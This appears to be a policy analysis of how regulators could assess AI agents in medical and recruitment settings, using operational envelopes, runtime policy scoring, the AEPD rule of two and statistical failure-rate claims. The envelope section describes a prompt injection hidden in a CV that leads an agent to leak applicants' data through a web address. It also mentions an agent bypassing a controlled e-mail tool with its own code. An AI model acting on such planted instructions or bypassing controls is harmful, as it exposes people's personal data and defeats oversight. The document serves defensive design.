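One night, the agent might consult the bed planner before the ward monitor for the first time, and the planner might recommend an ordinary bed. The agent would have chosen this sequence itself and acted on it within seconds, without anyone releasing it. A change plan protects patients because the manufacturer has time to test a change before it is used and can discard a version that fails. When an agent chooses its steps as it runs, the manufacturer has no time to test the new sequence first.

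The company could cover every sequence in advance by writing that the agent "may consult the four systems in any order", but the FDA could hardly evaluate that as a specific change. It would also misuse the plan, because a new sequence isn't a change to the device if the technical documentation describes the rules that generate workflows. In that case, the evidence that new sequences are safe has to come from the original assessment, not from a later change plan.

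Fibresolve shows how quickly that evidence becomes limited. It has two paths because it uses version 1 alone when information is missing. In the study, it took that path for 29 of the 300 patients, only eight of whom had the disease. Version 1 identified five of those eight, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 31% to 86%. IMVARIA could tolerate this uncertainty because it had also tested version 1 on all 300 patients.

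The hospital's agent has many more paths. If it consulted each of the four systems exactly once, it could do so in 24 orders. Spread evenly, 300 patients would provide 12 or 13 cases for each order, and perhaps three of those patients would have any particular complication. In reality the agent would use a few orders often and others almost never, so the rare ones might have no test cases. The company can still measure how often the agent fails overall, but it can't validate each path the way IMVARIA validated version 1.

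An agent could also change a device's intended use without the manufacturer deciding to change it. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer discovers during testing that its alarm software can predict instability, and then decides whether to offer this as a new function. An agent might detect that patients with steadily improving scores rarely deteriorate again, and start to suggest discharging them a day early. The manufacturer might first learn of this new function from ward staff.

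Doctors have always decided which devices to use and in what order, and no device authorisation lists their possible choices. Those choices are governed by the rules for doctors, who must pass examinations and work under supervision at first, and who can lose the right to practise. When an agent takes over some of these choices, the device rules have to cover work that the rules for doctors used to cover. The FDA has started to consider how that might work.

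### The FDA on generative AI and agents

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee devoted its first meeting, in 2024, to medical devices that use generative AI. In a summary, the FDA acknowledged that questions remained about how to regulate them. The committee's second meeting, in 2025, was about digital mental health devices, including those that use generative AI. According to an article on Mondaq, experts at that meeting called for a distinction between devices that people buy for themselves and prescription devices with clinical oversight.

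On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on regulating generative AI-enabled medical devices. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the agency had not previously set out a comprehensive vision for them. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) counts 26 questions for the public, including a group on agentic AI. The discussion paper is not guidance, and Innolitics adds in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that it proposes no change of policy and doesn't address whether the FDA's existing legal powers would cover its ideas.

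The paper outlines a way to assess risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of an error would be. Independence increases from providing information, to providing information that directs an action, to acting under supervision, to acting fully autonomously. In the hospital, the risk scorer provides information, the anaesthesia adviser directs an action by suggesting a dose, and the agent acts when it enrols a patient for monitoring.

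An agent may move along the first axis from one run to the next. It might only summarise a patient's results in one run, then assign the patient a bed in another. Its manufacturer would presumably have to classify it by the most independent action its permissions allow, since nobody can predict which kind of run comes next.

The FDA is considering a competency-based approach to assessment before sale. The agency says this is "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed", as quoted by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*, the approach would include benchmark tests outside the clinic, followed by clinical confirmation. Monitoring after sale would be proportionate to the risk.

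This seems to suit an agent better than a change plan. An examiner presents difficult cases and judges how the doctor handles them, without listing every sequence of steps the doctor might take. The hospital's agent could face similar cases, such as a risk score that contradicts the patient's notes. But examiners can assume that a doctor who manages a difficult heart attack will also recognise an easy one, whereas a language model can fail where no competent person would. The manufacturer can also replace the agent's model after the examination, and would still need something like a PCCP to do so.

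The paper also covers master files for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that such devices often run on. A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential information that a device manufacturer can refer to without seeing it. The AI Act largely leaves such exchanges to contracts between the companies.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and their advice varied widely. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes in principle but asks the FDA not to extend them to software outside the legal definition of a medical device. That boundary matters commercially, and Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies are concentrating on one area until the FDA clarifies what it will need, because "no one really wants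 to be the guinea pig".

The chief executive of UpDoc, which uses agentic AI to follow up patients between visits, praised the paper and said that leadership from the FDA mattered most. The agency has put AI among its guidance priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even if it issues a draft by then, the final version would probably come later. The guidance on change plans, which dealt with a simpler kind of software, took 20 months to go from draft to final version.

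## Assessing limits on an agent's actions instead of its workflows

A change plan can't cover steps that an agent chooses within seconds, so the evidence for those steps has to come from the first assessment. One proposal is to assess an operational envelope instead of workflows. The envelope is a set of stated limits on the agent's actions, data, permissions and conditions of use. The provider documents and tests these limits, and a conventional program outside the language model enforces them. Any sequence of steps within the limits then counts as foreseen, even if it has never occurred.

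### The model from automated driving

Engineers can't list every situation that a self-driving car might meet, so they specify its operational design domain, the conditions in which it has to work, such as motorways in daylight. The standard definition, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes, includes "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Testers then try to cover the essential scenarios within the domain.

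The idea has spread beyond cars. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, describes a German specification from 2025 that defines such domains for AI systems, and recommends them for every use of AI. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) adds rules to the physical conditions. In its example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy forbids this at certain hours. None of the later safety guarantees hold once the robot leaves its domain, so the software blocks any part of a plan that would take it outside that domain.

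The analogy between a car and an office agent is imperfect. A car can only steer, accelerate and brake, and its domain mostly describes its surroundings. A recruitment agent's actions are easier to limit than its surroundings, because a program can determine exactly whether the agent has called the e-mail tool, but not whether a CV resembles the ones the firm tested. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with landing aircraft by camera, points out that engineers mostly use machine learning because they can't specify the domain well. Similarly, the recruitment firm needs a language model largely because it can't list everything a CV might contain.

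### An envelope for the recruitment agent

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) divides an envelope into five parts: permitted actions, subject areas, safety properties that must always hold, legal rules, and the level of autonomy. In the paper's example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag suspicious transactions and file reports, but it may not approve loans and must never tell customers that it has reported them. A run is within the envelope only if every step passes every check.

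The recruitment firm might specify its envelope as follows, with invented figures:

| Part | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Shortlisting for entry-level shop and warehouse jobs |
| Tools | The 12 tools in the catalogue; the agent can't add others |
| Permissions | Read applications for the current vacancy; rank, mark as shortlisted, book interviews, draft messages; never reject or delete |
| Data | CVs, the job description, web pages about employers and qualifications; no searches for applicants' names |
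| Volume | Eight tool calls, 500 applications and ten invitations per run |
| Affected persons | Applicants for the vacancy; no contact with referees or current employers |
| Approval | A recruiter releases every message and decides what to do about every unreadable CV |
| Stopping | The agent reaches a limit, the program refuses two calls in a row, or the log or message queue fails |

As with the block on unknown e-mail addresses, the firm has to enforce these limits outside the model. In an example from Nannini and colleagues, an agent that summarises e-mails has access only to a function that reads the inbox, so it can't send or delete anything, whatever its instructions say. Similarly, the firm can give the recruitment agent a database account that can't open other vacancies.

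Some rows are harder to enforce than others. The program can count tool calls, but it can't check whether a vacancy labelled "warehouse worker" is really for a warehouse director. It can block searches that contain an applicant's exact name, but a misspelt name might get through.

The program also needs a plan for when the agent stops. If the agent stopped after reading 60 of 140 applications, a recruiter might mistake its partial ranking for the final one. The program should therefore mark the ranking as incomplete, cancel provisional interviews and hand the vacancy to a recruiter.

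### Two permitted actions that leak applicants' data

Suppose an applicant hides instructions in a CV for the agent to open a certain web address with the other applicants' names and phone numbers added to the end. The agent queries the applicant database and then opens the address. The envelope permits both actions. But opening a page sends its full address to whoever runs the site, so that person now has the names and numbers. The message queue doesn't help, because the agent hasn't sent a message. The firm probably thought of "open a web page" as a tool that only reads.

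A limit on either tool alone would also block useful work. The firm needs a rule about their order, such as one that stops the agent from opening a web page after it has used any of the three tools that return applicants' data (the database query, the CV reader and the scan converter). This rule would exclude about 30% of the 469,070,940 possible sequences and leave 329,478,372. An assessor can check the rule without running the remaining sequences, by trying to open a page after each of the three tools, with and without other steps in between, and seeing whether the program refuses.

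The rule would also stop the agent from checking an employer it has just found in a CV. The firm could exempt addresses that the search tool returned and the model hasn't altered. The program would have to remember the search results to apply this exemption, so the rule would still depend on earlier steps.

### Scoring each step in light of the steps before it

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, provide a general form for such rules. Before each step, a program outside the agent evaluates every policy *j* with a policy function:

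π*ⱼ*(*A*, *Pᵢ*, *s\**, Σ) → [0, 1]

*A* is the agent's identity and registered details, *Pᵢ* is the sequence of steps so far, *s\** is the step the agent proposes, and Σ is a record that all the organisation's agents share. The result is the probability that the proposed step would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that ignores the earlier steps. Instructions to the model aren't a case, because they can't stop a step.

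One of their example policies covers data leaving the organisation. The score is the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, divided by the highest possible sensitivity. If the firm rates the sensitivity of applicants' phone numbers 8 out of 10, opening an outside web page scores 0 at the start of the run and 0.8 after the agent has read those numbers.

The program then combines the results of all policies into a violation score for the step:

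*vᵢ* = 1 − ∏*ⱼ*(1 − π*ⱼ*)

If a second policy returns 0.5, the score is 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9. The organisation sets score thresholds that determine whether the program lets the step go ahead, pauses the agent (for example to ask a person), or ends the run.

The formula gives a true probability only if the policies are independent, and two policies triggered by the same thing will push the score too high. Low scores also accumulate, so ten policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.40. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that a large set of policies could block steps that no single policy would.

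The organisation also sets a budget, *B*, and tries to get as much useful work as possible from all its agents while keeping the expected total of their violation scores at or below *B*. A budget of 0.1 means it accepts an average of 0.1 violating tasks being completed at any moment. However, the total counts only the score of each task's last step. If the recruitment agent leaked phone numbers in its fifth call and checked a calendar in its eighth and last, the data policy would return 0 for the last step, and the leak wouldn't count towards the budget. Counting the highest score in each run would avoid this.

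Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments. They describe working software from Kyvvu, a company with which Kaptein and Khan are affiliated. The software's scores indicate how serious a concern is, but nobody has calibrated them against actual violations, so a score of 0.8 doesn't yet mean an 80% chance of a violation, and the budget doesn't yet correspond to a number of violations. A provider can avoid this problem by using rules that return only 0 or 1, as six of the paper's eight example policies do. Such rules also suit an assessment, because an assessor who enters the same steps will always get the same answer.

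### The Spanish guidance and its rule of two

Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) recommends many of the same limits in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (February 2026). The document is for organisations that use agents to process personal data, so in the recruitment example it mainly concerns the supermarket chain. The chain can set tighter limits than the firm did, but loosening them beyond what the firm assessed might count as a substantial modification and make the chain the provider.

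The guidance includes a "rule of 2" for three features of an agent: processing uncontrolled information, accessing sensitive information, and acting automatically. An agent should not have all three without human supervision. AEPD traces the rule to browser security in 2021, while Nannini and colleagues credit the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" and a version for agents that Meta published in October 2025. An agent may combine two features on these conditions:

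- **Uncontrolled and sensitive information:** a person supervises every action that has an effect inside or outside the organisation.
- **Sensitive information and automatic action:** the agent processes only information whose integrity and security the organisation can guarantee.
- **Uncontrolled information and automatic action:** the agent has no access to sensitive information or personal data.

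The recruitment agent has all three features. It reads CVs from strangers, has access to the applicant database, and books interviews without asking. It can't do its job without CVs or applicants' data, so a recruiter has to supervise its actions. The recruiter does this for e-mails through the message queue, but the envelope in the table lets the agent book interviews and mark people as shortlisted by itself, so the envelope fails the rule. The firm could fix this fairly easily by having the recruiter confirm the booking and the new status when releasing the invitation. AEPD also counts changes to an agent's long-term memory as actions, so a recruiter would have to supervise any notes the agent saves for later runs.

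The rule would also prevent the leak of phone numbers, but only if the firm recognises that opening a web page is an action with an outside effect.

AEPD calls the rule a minimum focused on cybersecurity. It also recommends a list of approved services, limits on tools and data for each purpose, human approval before irreversible actions, a maximum number of steps, and "circuit breakers" that stop the agent if, for instance, it gets into a loop or accesses data in bulk. Another option is to bring back a small part of the fixed workflow where the order matters most, by fixing the main stages of a task and letting the agent work out the details of each. The recruitment firm could require the agent to read every application before it ranks anyone, but let it decide how to read them.

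Approval helps only if the person approving can review the action properly. AEPD says that reviewers need the authority to change a decision, enough information, and enough time for each case. A recruiter who finds 200 items in the queue on Friday afternoon doesn't have that time. Nannini and colleagues suggest pausing only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval, so the agent can continue with the others. This would reduce the pressure to approve quickly, but not the number of items to review.

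### Browsers and code interpreters

Each of the agent's 12 tools does something fairly specific. If the firm added a code interpreter, the catalogue would gain only one entry, but the agent could write programs to do almost anything. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes its own function for sending e-mail, bypassing the e-mail tool that the organisation controls. The log might show only that the agent ran code.

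An agent that can click and type in a browser causes a similar problem. On a recruitment website, one click might open a CV and another might reject all 140 applicants. The surrounding program may detect only that the agent clicked at a certain point on the screen.

According to Nannini and colleagues, the EU's draft cybersecurity standard for AI explicitly identifies open-ended code execution as a risk. They also report that the group writing a cybersecurity standard for browsers under the Cyber Resilience Act had agreed to leave out browsers with agent functions, because there was too little experience with them and the technology was changing too fast. So a provider that gives its agent such a browser can't expect much help from that standard.

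One solution is to limit what the tool can affect. The firm can run the code interpreter in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with no internet connection, no passwords and only a copy of the data it needs. The agent can then run any calculation but can't send the result to anyone outside. For the browser, the firm can use an account that can view applications but not reject them. If a website offers only accounts with full rights, the agent shouldn't use it without supervision. AEPD suggests doing without web access where a prepared collection of documents is enough. A list of recognised forklift certificates, for example, might replace many of the recruitment agent's searches.

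These measures don't control what the agent does with the results. Without leaving the sandbox, it could write a script that scores applicants by their distance from the shop and use those scores in its ranking. People from poorer districts might then lose their chance of an interview.

### Discrimination within the limits

The recruitment agent could keep to every limit in the table and still rank otherwise identical CVs lower when they carry certain names. It would pass Tuan and Sanyal's test, because each step in the run is permitted. The discrimination appears only when someone compares the results for different applicants, so an envelope that checks one run at a time can't detect it, even if each check covers every earlier step in that run.

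Tuan and Sanyal describe a similar real failure. They ran an agent alongside the normal process at a Vietnamese bank to check new customers against sanctions lists. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations list because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The agent was authorized to make these checks, so tighter permissions wouldn't have prevented the error. If the recruitment agent mishandled Polish names in the same way, it might fail to match applicants with their certificates and rank them lower.

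Nannini and colleagues cite a survey by security researchers, which concludes that current defences don't prevent agents from causing harm through permissions they legitimately hold.

An envelope therefore can't replace tests of how well the agent does its work, including how often it fails for different groups of applicants, but it does limit the damage when the work is bad. An agent that can't send rejections may still produce an unfair ranking, but a recruiter can correct it before anyone is rejected.

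### How wide the envelope should be

The firm decides how strict to make the agent's limits. If it writes that the agent "may use any available tool for recruitment purposes", nearly everything the agent does will be within the limits, and an assessor who confirms this will learn almost nothing. If it allows only three tools at any point, the agent is close to a fixed workflow again and offers the supermarket little advantage over conventional software.

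It's hard to decide in advance how wide the limits should be to be useful. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes that experts traditionally write operational design domains by hand early in development, and that defining them remains difficult even though several regulatory frameworks rely on them. The recruitment firm would also have to set its limits before it knows what customers will ask the agent to do.

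It makes sense to allow an agent only the actions that the evidence supports. Tuan and Sanyal's framework does this by requiring more test scenarios and a higher pass mark for agents with more autonomy. They propose a certificate for agents whose tests cover at least 95% of the applicable regulatory requirements. An agent that passes at least 95% of its scenarios gets approval. If it passes between 80% and 95%, a person decides whether to approve it.

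Their pilot study fell far short of that coverage. They used a language model to write 60 sets of 30 test scenarios, and compared these with 125 legal requirements from finance, banking, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam. They tried four ways of generating the scenarios:

| Information given to the model | Requirements covered | Deliberate faults detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
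| Agent's role and industry only | 41% | 48% |
| Invented users and types of scenario | 33% | 53% |
| Extracts from a description of the industry and its rules | 45% | 57% |
| The same description in structured form | 48% | 40% |

The structured description, the paper's own method, covered the most requirements, but only its lead over the invented users was statistically significant. It also detected the fewest faults, though with only 25 faults this may be chance. The result gives no reason to assume that a test set with better legal coverage will find more faults. Larger sets would presumably cover more than 48%, but nobody has yet shown that they would reach 95%.

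The pass mark is also too crude for some limits. An agent that leaked applicants' data in one of 30 scenarios would pass 96.7% of them and get approval. The firm should accept no test failures for rules that a program enforces, such as the ban on opening web pages after reading CVs, but it can be more tolerant about the quality of the ranking.

Tuan and Sanyal's certificate becomes invalid when the agent's code, its model or the description of the industry's rules changes. This is stricter than the AI Act, which allows changes that the provider foresaw. But changes to the agent's saved notes don't invalidate the certificate, so an agent with a memory could drift far from its tested behaviour while its certificate stays valid, unless the provider also saves and compares versions of its memory.

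### Whether permitted sequences are "foreseen or planned"

If the documentation describes the rules that generate workflows, a new sequence of steps isn't a change to the system, so it doesn't matter whether the firm foresaw it. If an authority still treated the sequence as a change, the firm would argue that it had foreseen every sequence within the limits on the agent's actions.

The firm's argument is compatible with the wording of Article 3(23), which doesn't explicitly require a provider to foresee each change individually. It's normal to foresee a type of event without knowing the details. For example, a lift manufacturer foresees that people will overload the lift without knowing who will do it.

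However, the provider has to foresee the change *in the conformity assessment*, which is meant to demonstrate compliance. The provider therefore needs evidence that sequences of the relevant kind meet the requirements, and a sentence that permits every sequence doesn't provide it.

Nannini and colleagues' distinction between anticipated behaviour and drift supports the same conclusion. They call anticipated behaviour the agent's "normal operating envelope", and it includes only what the provider has tested and documented. Behaviour doesn't fall within the envelope just because the agent was allowed to use each tool. The employer check that marked down six applicants used only permitted tools and would still fall outside the envelope.

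The hardest case is a sequence that breaks no limit but is unlike anything in the tests. The firm could catch many of these sequences with another limit. Twelve tools allow 144 possible pairs of consecutive calls, and the firm can list the pairs that occurred in its 10,000 test runs. If the agent tries a pair that isn't on the list, the program pauses it and requests a recruiter's approval. AEPD also names unusual behaviour as a reason to require human approval. The check is crude, because a familiar pair of tools can still process unfamiliar data, but it gives the firm a much better basis for saying that it foresaw what the agent did without approval.

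If an authority accepts that the firm foresaw a sequence, the firm doesn't need a new assessment because of it, but the agent still has to meet the Act's requirements. If a permitted sequence turns out to discriminate, the firm can't defend itself by saying that the agent stayed within the assessed limits. The firm has argued that the agent hasn't changed since the assessment, so the agent probably didn't comply when the firm signed the declaration of conformity.

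## Assessing a measured failure rate for a limited period

An agent can stay within the limits on its actions and still do its job badly. Before sale, the recruitment firm can measure how often this happens by running the agent many times and counting the failures. It is harder to determine what that count proves about later runs.

### What 3,000 runs without a failure prove

Suppose the agent handles each application in a separate run, and a run fails if the agent loses the application or ranks it without reading it. The firm tests 3,000 applications and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare fault may not have turned up in the sample.

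To find out how high the rate could be, the firm can look for the rate at which a clean result becomes unlikely. If every run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 3,000 runs, the bound is about 0.1%. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% would complete 3,000 runs without a failure only about 5% of the time.

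If the supermarket chain receives 200,000 applications a year, a failure rate of 0.1% means about 200 lost applicants. The firm can't rule out that many on this evidence, though the agent may well lose far fewer or none. To get the bound down to 20, the firm would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. A single failure in the original 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%, or more than 300 applicants a year.

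The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. In the firm's earlier test plan, the agent worked through 2,000 mock vacancies five times each. If it always did the same thing with the same vacancy, the repeats would add no information, and a test with no failures would give a bound of 0.15% instead of the 0.03% that 10,000 independent runs would give.

### Runs unlike those in the tests

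Suppose that 5% of real runs use kinds of sequence that never occurred in the tests, such as a web search followed by a query about an applicant's former employer. The 3,000 test runs provide no evidence about these. In the worst case they would all fail, and the total failure rate would be:

(0.95 × 0.1%) + 5% ≈ 5.1%

That is about 10,200 applications a year instead of 200. More tests of the familiar kinds would hardly help, because even a perfect record on those would leave a possible overall failure rate of 5%. Nobody would expect every unfamiliar run to fail, but the test results don't show whether 1% or 50% of them would.

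If the agent paused at every untested pair of tools, the bound would cover most of what it does on its own. But recruiters might have to handle 10,000 paused runs a year, or about 40 every working day.

Even if the tests include every kind of run, the proportions may be wrong. Suppose the agent loses 0.02% of readable CVs and 0.5% of scanned ones. If 2% of the test CVs are scans, the overall failure rate is about 0.03%. If 21% of real applicants send scans, as in the example with 30 unreadable CVs out of 140, the rate is about 0.12%. The same agent would then meet a limit of 0.1% in the tests but exceed it with real applicants.

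### How consistently agents repeat a task

Researchers have started to measure how much an agent's behaviour varies when it repeats the same task. Their studies use real models, unlike the simulations behind the Agent Stability Index. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) tested six models from three providers on 19 tasks, including scheduling, data retrieval and deliberately ambiguous requests. It recorded 1,140 runs, an average of ten per model on each task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents scored 0.87 for choosing the same tools in the same order, but only 0.69 for giving those tools the same inputs.

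The agents completed 90.2% of runs correctly where the order of tools was consistent and 61.2% where it wasn't. Whether the inputs varied had no significant relationship with correctness. The firm could therefore treat an unstable order of tools as a warning sign, without having to decide which shortlist was right. But a vague task might cause both the instability and the errors, so forcing the agent into one order wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate.

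*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks, which involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times. The paper calculates outcome consistency for each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful attempts. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, while one that succeeds in four attempts out of five scores 0.36.

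Outcome consistency was low for all the models. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but varied the order. That seems to conflict with the score of 0.87 in the other study, perhaps because the tasks and measures differed. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and very small on the general tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

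The newest models did get better at estimating how likely they were to be right, and they broke far fewer of the customer-service rules. Most models also coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random, but many did worse when the researchers only rephrased the instructions. If the firm always tests with requests for "a shortlist of five", the measured failure rate may not hold when a recruiter asks "who should we see on Monday?"

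Rabanser and colleagues caution that they used only two benchmarks, with one surrounding program for each. They also set the models' randomness to zero where they could, which may make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use. Models released since mid-2026 may do better.

The bound of 0.1% still holds when consistency is low, because an agent that fails at random still has a failure rate. But one success on a difficult CV is weak evidence that the agent handles that CV reliably. An agent that handles a particular CV correctly 80% of the time will usually pass a single test on it, but will pass five in a row only about a third of the time. Low consistency also makes it harder for the firm to reproduce a failure when an applicant complains.

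### A claim with a failure rate and an expiry

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes to build these limits into the assessment itself. Instead of certifying that a system conforms, the assessment would support a claim that the system fails less often than a stated threshold, under stated conditions, until the claim expires. For the recruitment agent, the main parts of such a claim might look like this, with invented values:

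| Part of the claim | Value for the recruitment agent |
| --- | --- |
| Configuration digest | A code that identifies the exact model version, instructions, tools, memory and resource limits |
| Declared mixture | 79% readable CVs, 21% scans |
| Failure threshold | 0.1% of applications |
| Certification level | At most a 5% chance of passing an agent that fails at the threshold rate or more |
| Monitoring level | At most a 5% chance of a false alarm while the claim is still true |
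| Horizon | 50,000 applications |
| Fallback | Recruiters sort the applications themselves |

The **configuration digest** is a code that a program computes from the agent's components. If anyone alters a component, the digest no longer matches. The **monitoring level** determines how readily the provider raises an alarm after sale. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real deterioration. The **horizon** is the number of tasks for which the claim holds, which the firm could convert into a date. If the supermarket receives 200,000 applications a year, a horizon of 50,000 lasts about three months. The fallback takes over when the claim expires, an alarm sounds or the digest doesn't match.

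The 3,000 clean runs would be just enough to certify this claim. But because the test allows no failures, even a good agent that loses only 0.02% of applications, a fifth of the threshold, would fail it about 45% of the time. With 10,000 runs, the firm could allow four failures at the same level of confidence, and the same agent would pass about 95% of the time.

A CE marking shows only that the provider has declared the system compliant. It doesn't show how often the system fails, how confident the provider is, or how many more uses the evidence covers. The Act does require the provider to declare the agent's accuracy in the instructions for use, so the supermarket would get some figures. deVadoss objects that the Act attaches no confidence level or time limit to these figures. This goes slightly too far, because Article 44 limits certificates from notified bodies to five years for Annex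 I systems and four for Annex III systems. But the recruitment agent goes through internal control, so it has no certificate to expire.

deVadoss compares the expiring claim to an aircraft's airworthiness certificate, which remains effective only while the operator maintains the aircraft as the rules require. An airline can see when maintenance is due, however, whereas nobody knows how quickly the evidence about a recruitment agent goes out of date. The paper provides no method for deriving the horizon. It also leaves open what to do when the agent changes its own surroundings, for example because applicants learn which phrases it ranks highly and start using them.

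Monitoring can catch some of these changes before the claim expires, but it works much better for large ones. deVadoss simulated 2,000 streams of 2,000 tasks in which the failure rate rose halfway through. When the rate rose from 2% to 20%, the monitor raised an alarm every time, after 55 tasks on average. When it rose to 8%, the monitor missed the change in more than half of the streams. All the paper's results come from simulations, not from working agents. For the recruitment agent, a rise from 0.05% to 0.2% would add only 15 failures in 10,000 applications, and the firm would notice them only if someone checked what had happened to each applicant.

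The fallback can also cause delays. If the supermarket switches the agent off in December and three recruiters have to sort 20,000 applications by hand, the number of AI failures falls to zero, but some applicants may wait until February for an answer. deVadoss therefore wants incident figures to include how often people had to take over and what it cost.

### Whether every change is a modification

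Under deVadoss's proposal, any change to the configuration counts as a substantial modification. This rule is easy to apply because it only requires checking whether two codes match, and a provider can't argue that a new language model is a minor update. It would have immediately settled several of the disputes over changes to the recruitment agent.

It is also much stricter than Article 3(23), which covers only changes that affect compliance or alter the system's purpose. Correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions would change the digest, and so would a security patch. A firm that has to repeat its assessment before installing a patch may leave customers exposed in the meantime. Memory is also part of the configuration, so if the agent saves a note after every run, each run would invalidate the claim. The firm would have to freeze the memory or release new notes in tested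 batches.

The digest also has gaps. If the firm rents its language model over the internet, it can record the version name but can't compute a code from weights it doesn't have. And the digest stays the same when conditions outside the system change, for example when a recruitment website starts delivering all CVs as images.

A milder version, in which a mismatch would require the firm to repeat its tests, would fit the Act better. The results would help decide whether the change affected compliance. If the tests run automatically, 3,000 runs for every update may be practical.

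Frequent retesting, though, gives an unreliable agent more chances to pass by luck. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-run test. If the firm submits 24 versions with this failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 71%. The firm could keep the total chance of a wrong pass within 5% by making each test stricter than the last, for instance by allowing a 2.5% chance of error on the first test and halving it each time. The first test would then require about 3,700 runs without a failure, and the tenth about 9,900.

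deVadoss simulated 24 rounds of retesting in which 30% of the versions were unacceptable because their failure rate was exactly at the threshold. The audits always had 400 cases:

| Rule for retesting | At least one unacceptable version passed | Acceptable versions that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same permitted error every time | 23% of simulations | 94% |
| Permitted error halves every time | 1% | 21% |
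| Budget grows with each pass, shrinks with each failure | 34% | 92% |

The last rule limits the share of passes that are mistaken, which was about 3%, but not the chance of at least one mistaken pass. An authority that cares about the average quality of agents on the market might accept this, but an applicant who gets one of the bad versions probably wouldn't. The Act contains no rule of this kind, and under internal control nobody outside the firm would know how many versions had failed before one passed.

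### An error budget for discrimination

An agent that loses 200 of 200,000 people's applications stays within a limit of 0.1% whether the losses are spread randomly or all fall on people with Polish names. In the second case, if that group makes up 1% of applicants, or 2,000 people, one in ten of them would lose the chance of an interview.

The 3,000 test runs probably wouldn't reveal this. They would include about 30 applicants from the group, and 30 runs without a failure give an upper bound of 9.5% on the group's failure rate. In an example from deVadoss, a group that makes up 1% of cases has a failure rate of 15%, three times the permitted rate, while everyone else has a rate of 2%. The system would pass an audit of 400 cases 85% of the time and an audit of 1,600 cases almost every time. The larger audit protects the group less because it measures the average failure rate more precisely,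 and that average is below the permitted rate.

deVadoss calculates that an audit would need 312 members of the group to check it separately, and therefore 31,200 cases if it sampled in proportion to real use. The recruitment firm could do this with fewer cases because it writes its own mock CVs and can write more for that group. It would still need 3,000 runs without a failure for each group to support the 0.1% limit. It would also have to choose the groups beforehand, so it might miss an agent that treats women and older applicants fairly on average but treats older women badly.

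Measuring discrimination in the ranking is harder than counting lost files. Agents vary from run to run, so a single pair of identical CVs ranked differently under different names doesn't prove discrimination. The firm has to look for a pattern over many pairs. If the differences are random, each name should rank higher about half the time.

A low rate wouldn't settle the legal question either. The Act's risk management rules allow some remaining risk if the provider can judge it acceptable, so a failure rate fits them fairly well. Equality law, however, protects each applicant individually. If the agent ranked someone lower because of ethnic origin, the firm can't justify this by saying that it had set a limit of 200 such cases and only 40 had occurred. It seems reasonable to use the limit to decide when the firm must investigate or switch the agent off, but not to treat discrimination below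 it as permitted.

deVadoss's basic model also gives every failure the same weight, so leaking the whole applicant database would count no more than losing one CV. The firm would do better to make separate claims for separate harms.

### What developers publish, and who checks it

Few providers have published anything close to a failure rate for their agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used general-purpose agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Eleven were advertised for automating business functions such as human resources, sales and support. On safety, they found:

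- no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents
- no information about third-party testing for 23
- a safety document specific to the agent, and not just its underlying model, for only four
- no public information in 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact

Platforms for building business agents did worst, with 66% of these entries empty. Nine of the 30 agents had published capability results, often without comparable information on safety.

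Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and correspondence with the developers, and didn't test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. Some developers may have run tests they never published, and the Index leaves out specialised products such as recruitment-only agents. Still, a firm that builds a recruitment tool on one of these platforms would have little published evidence to start from.

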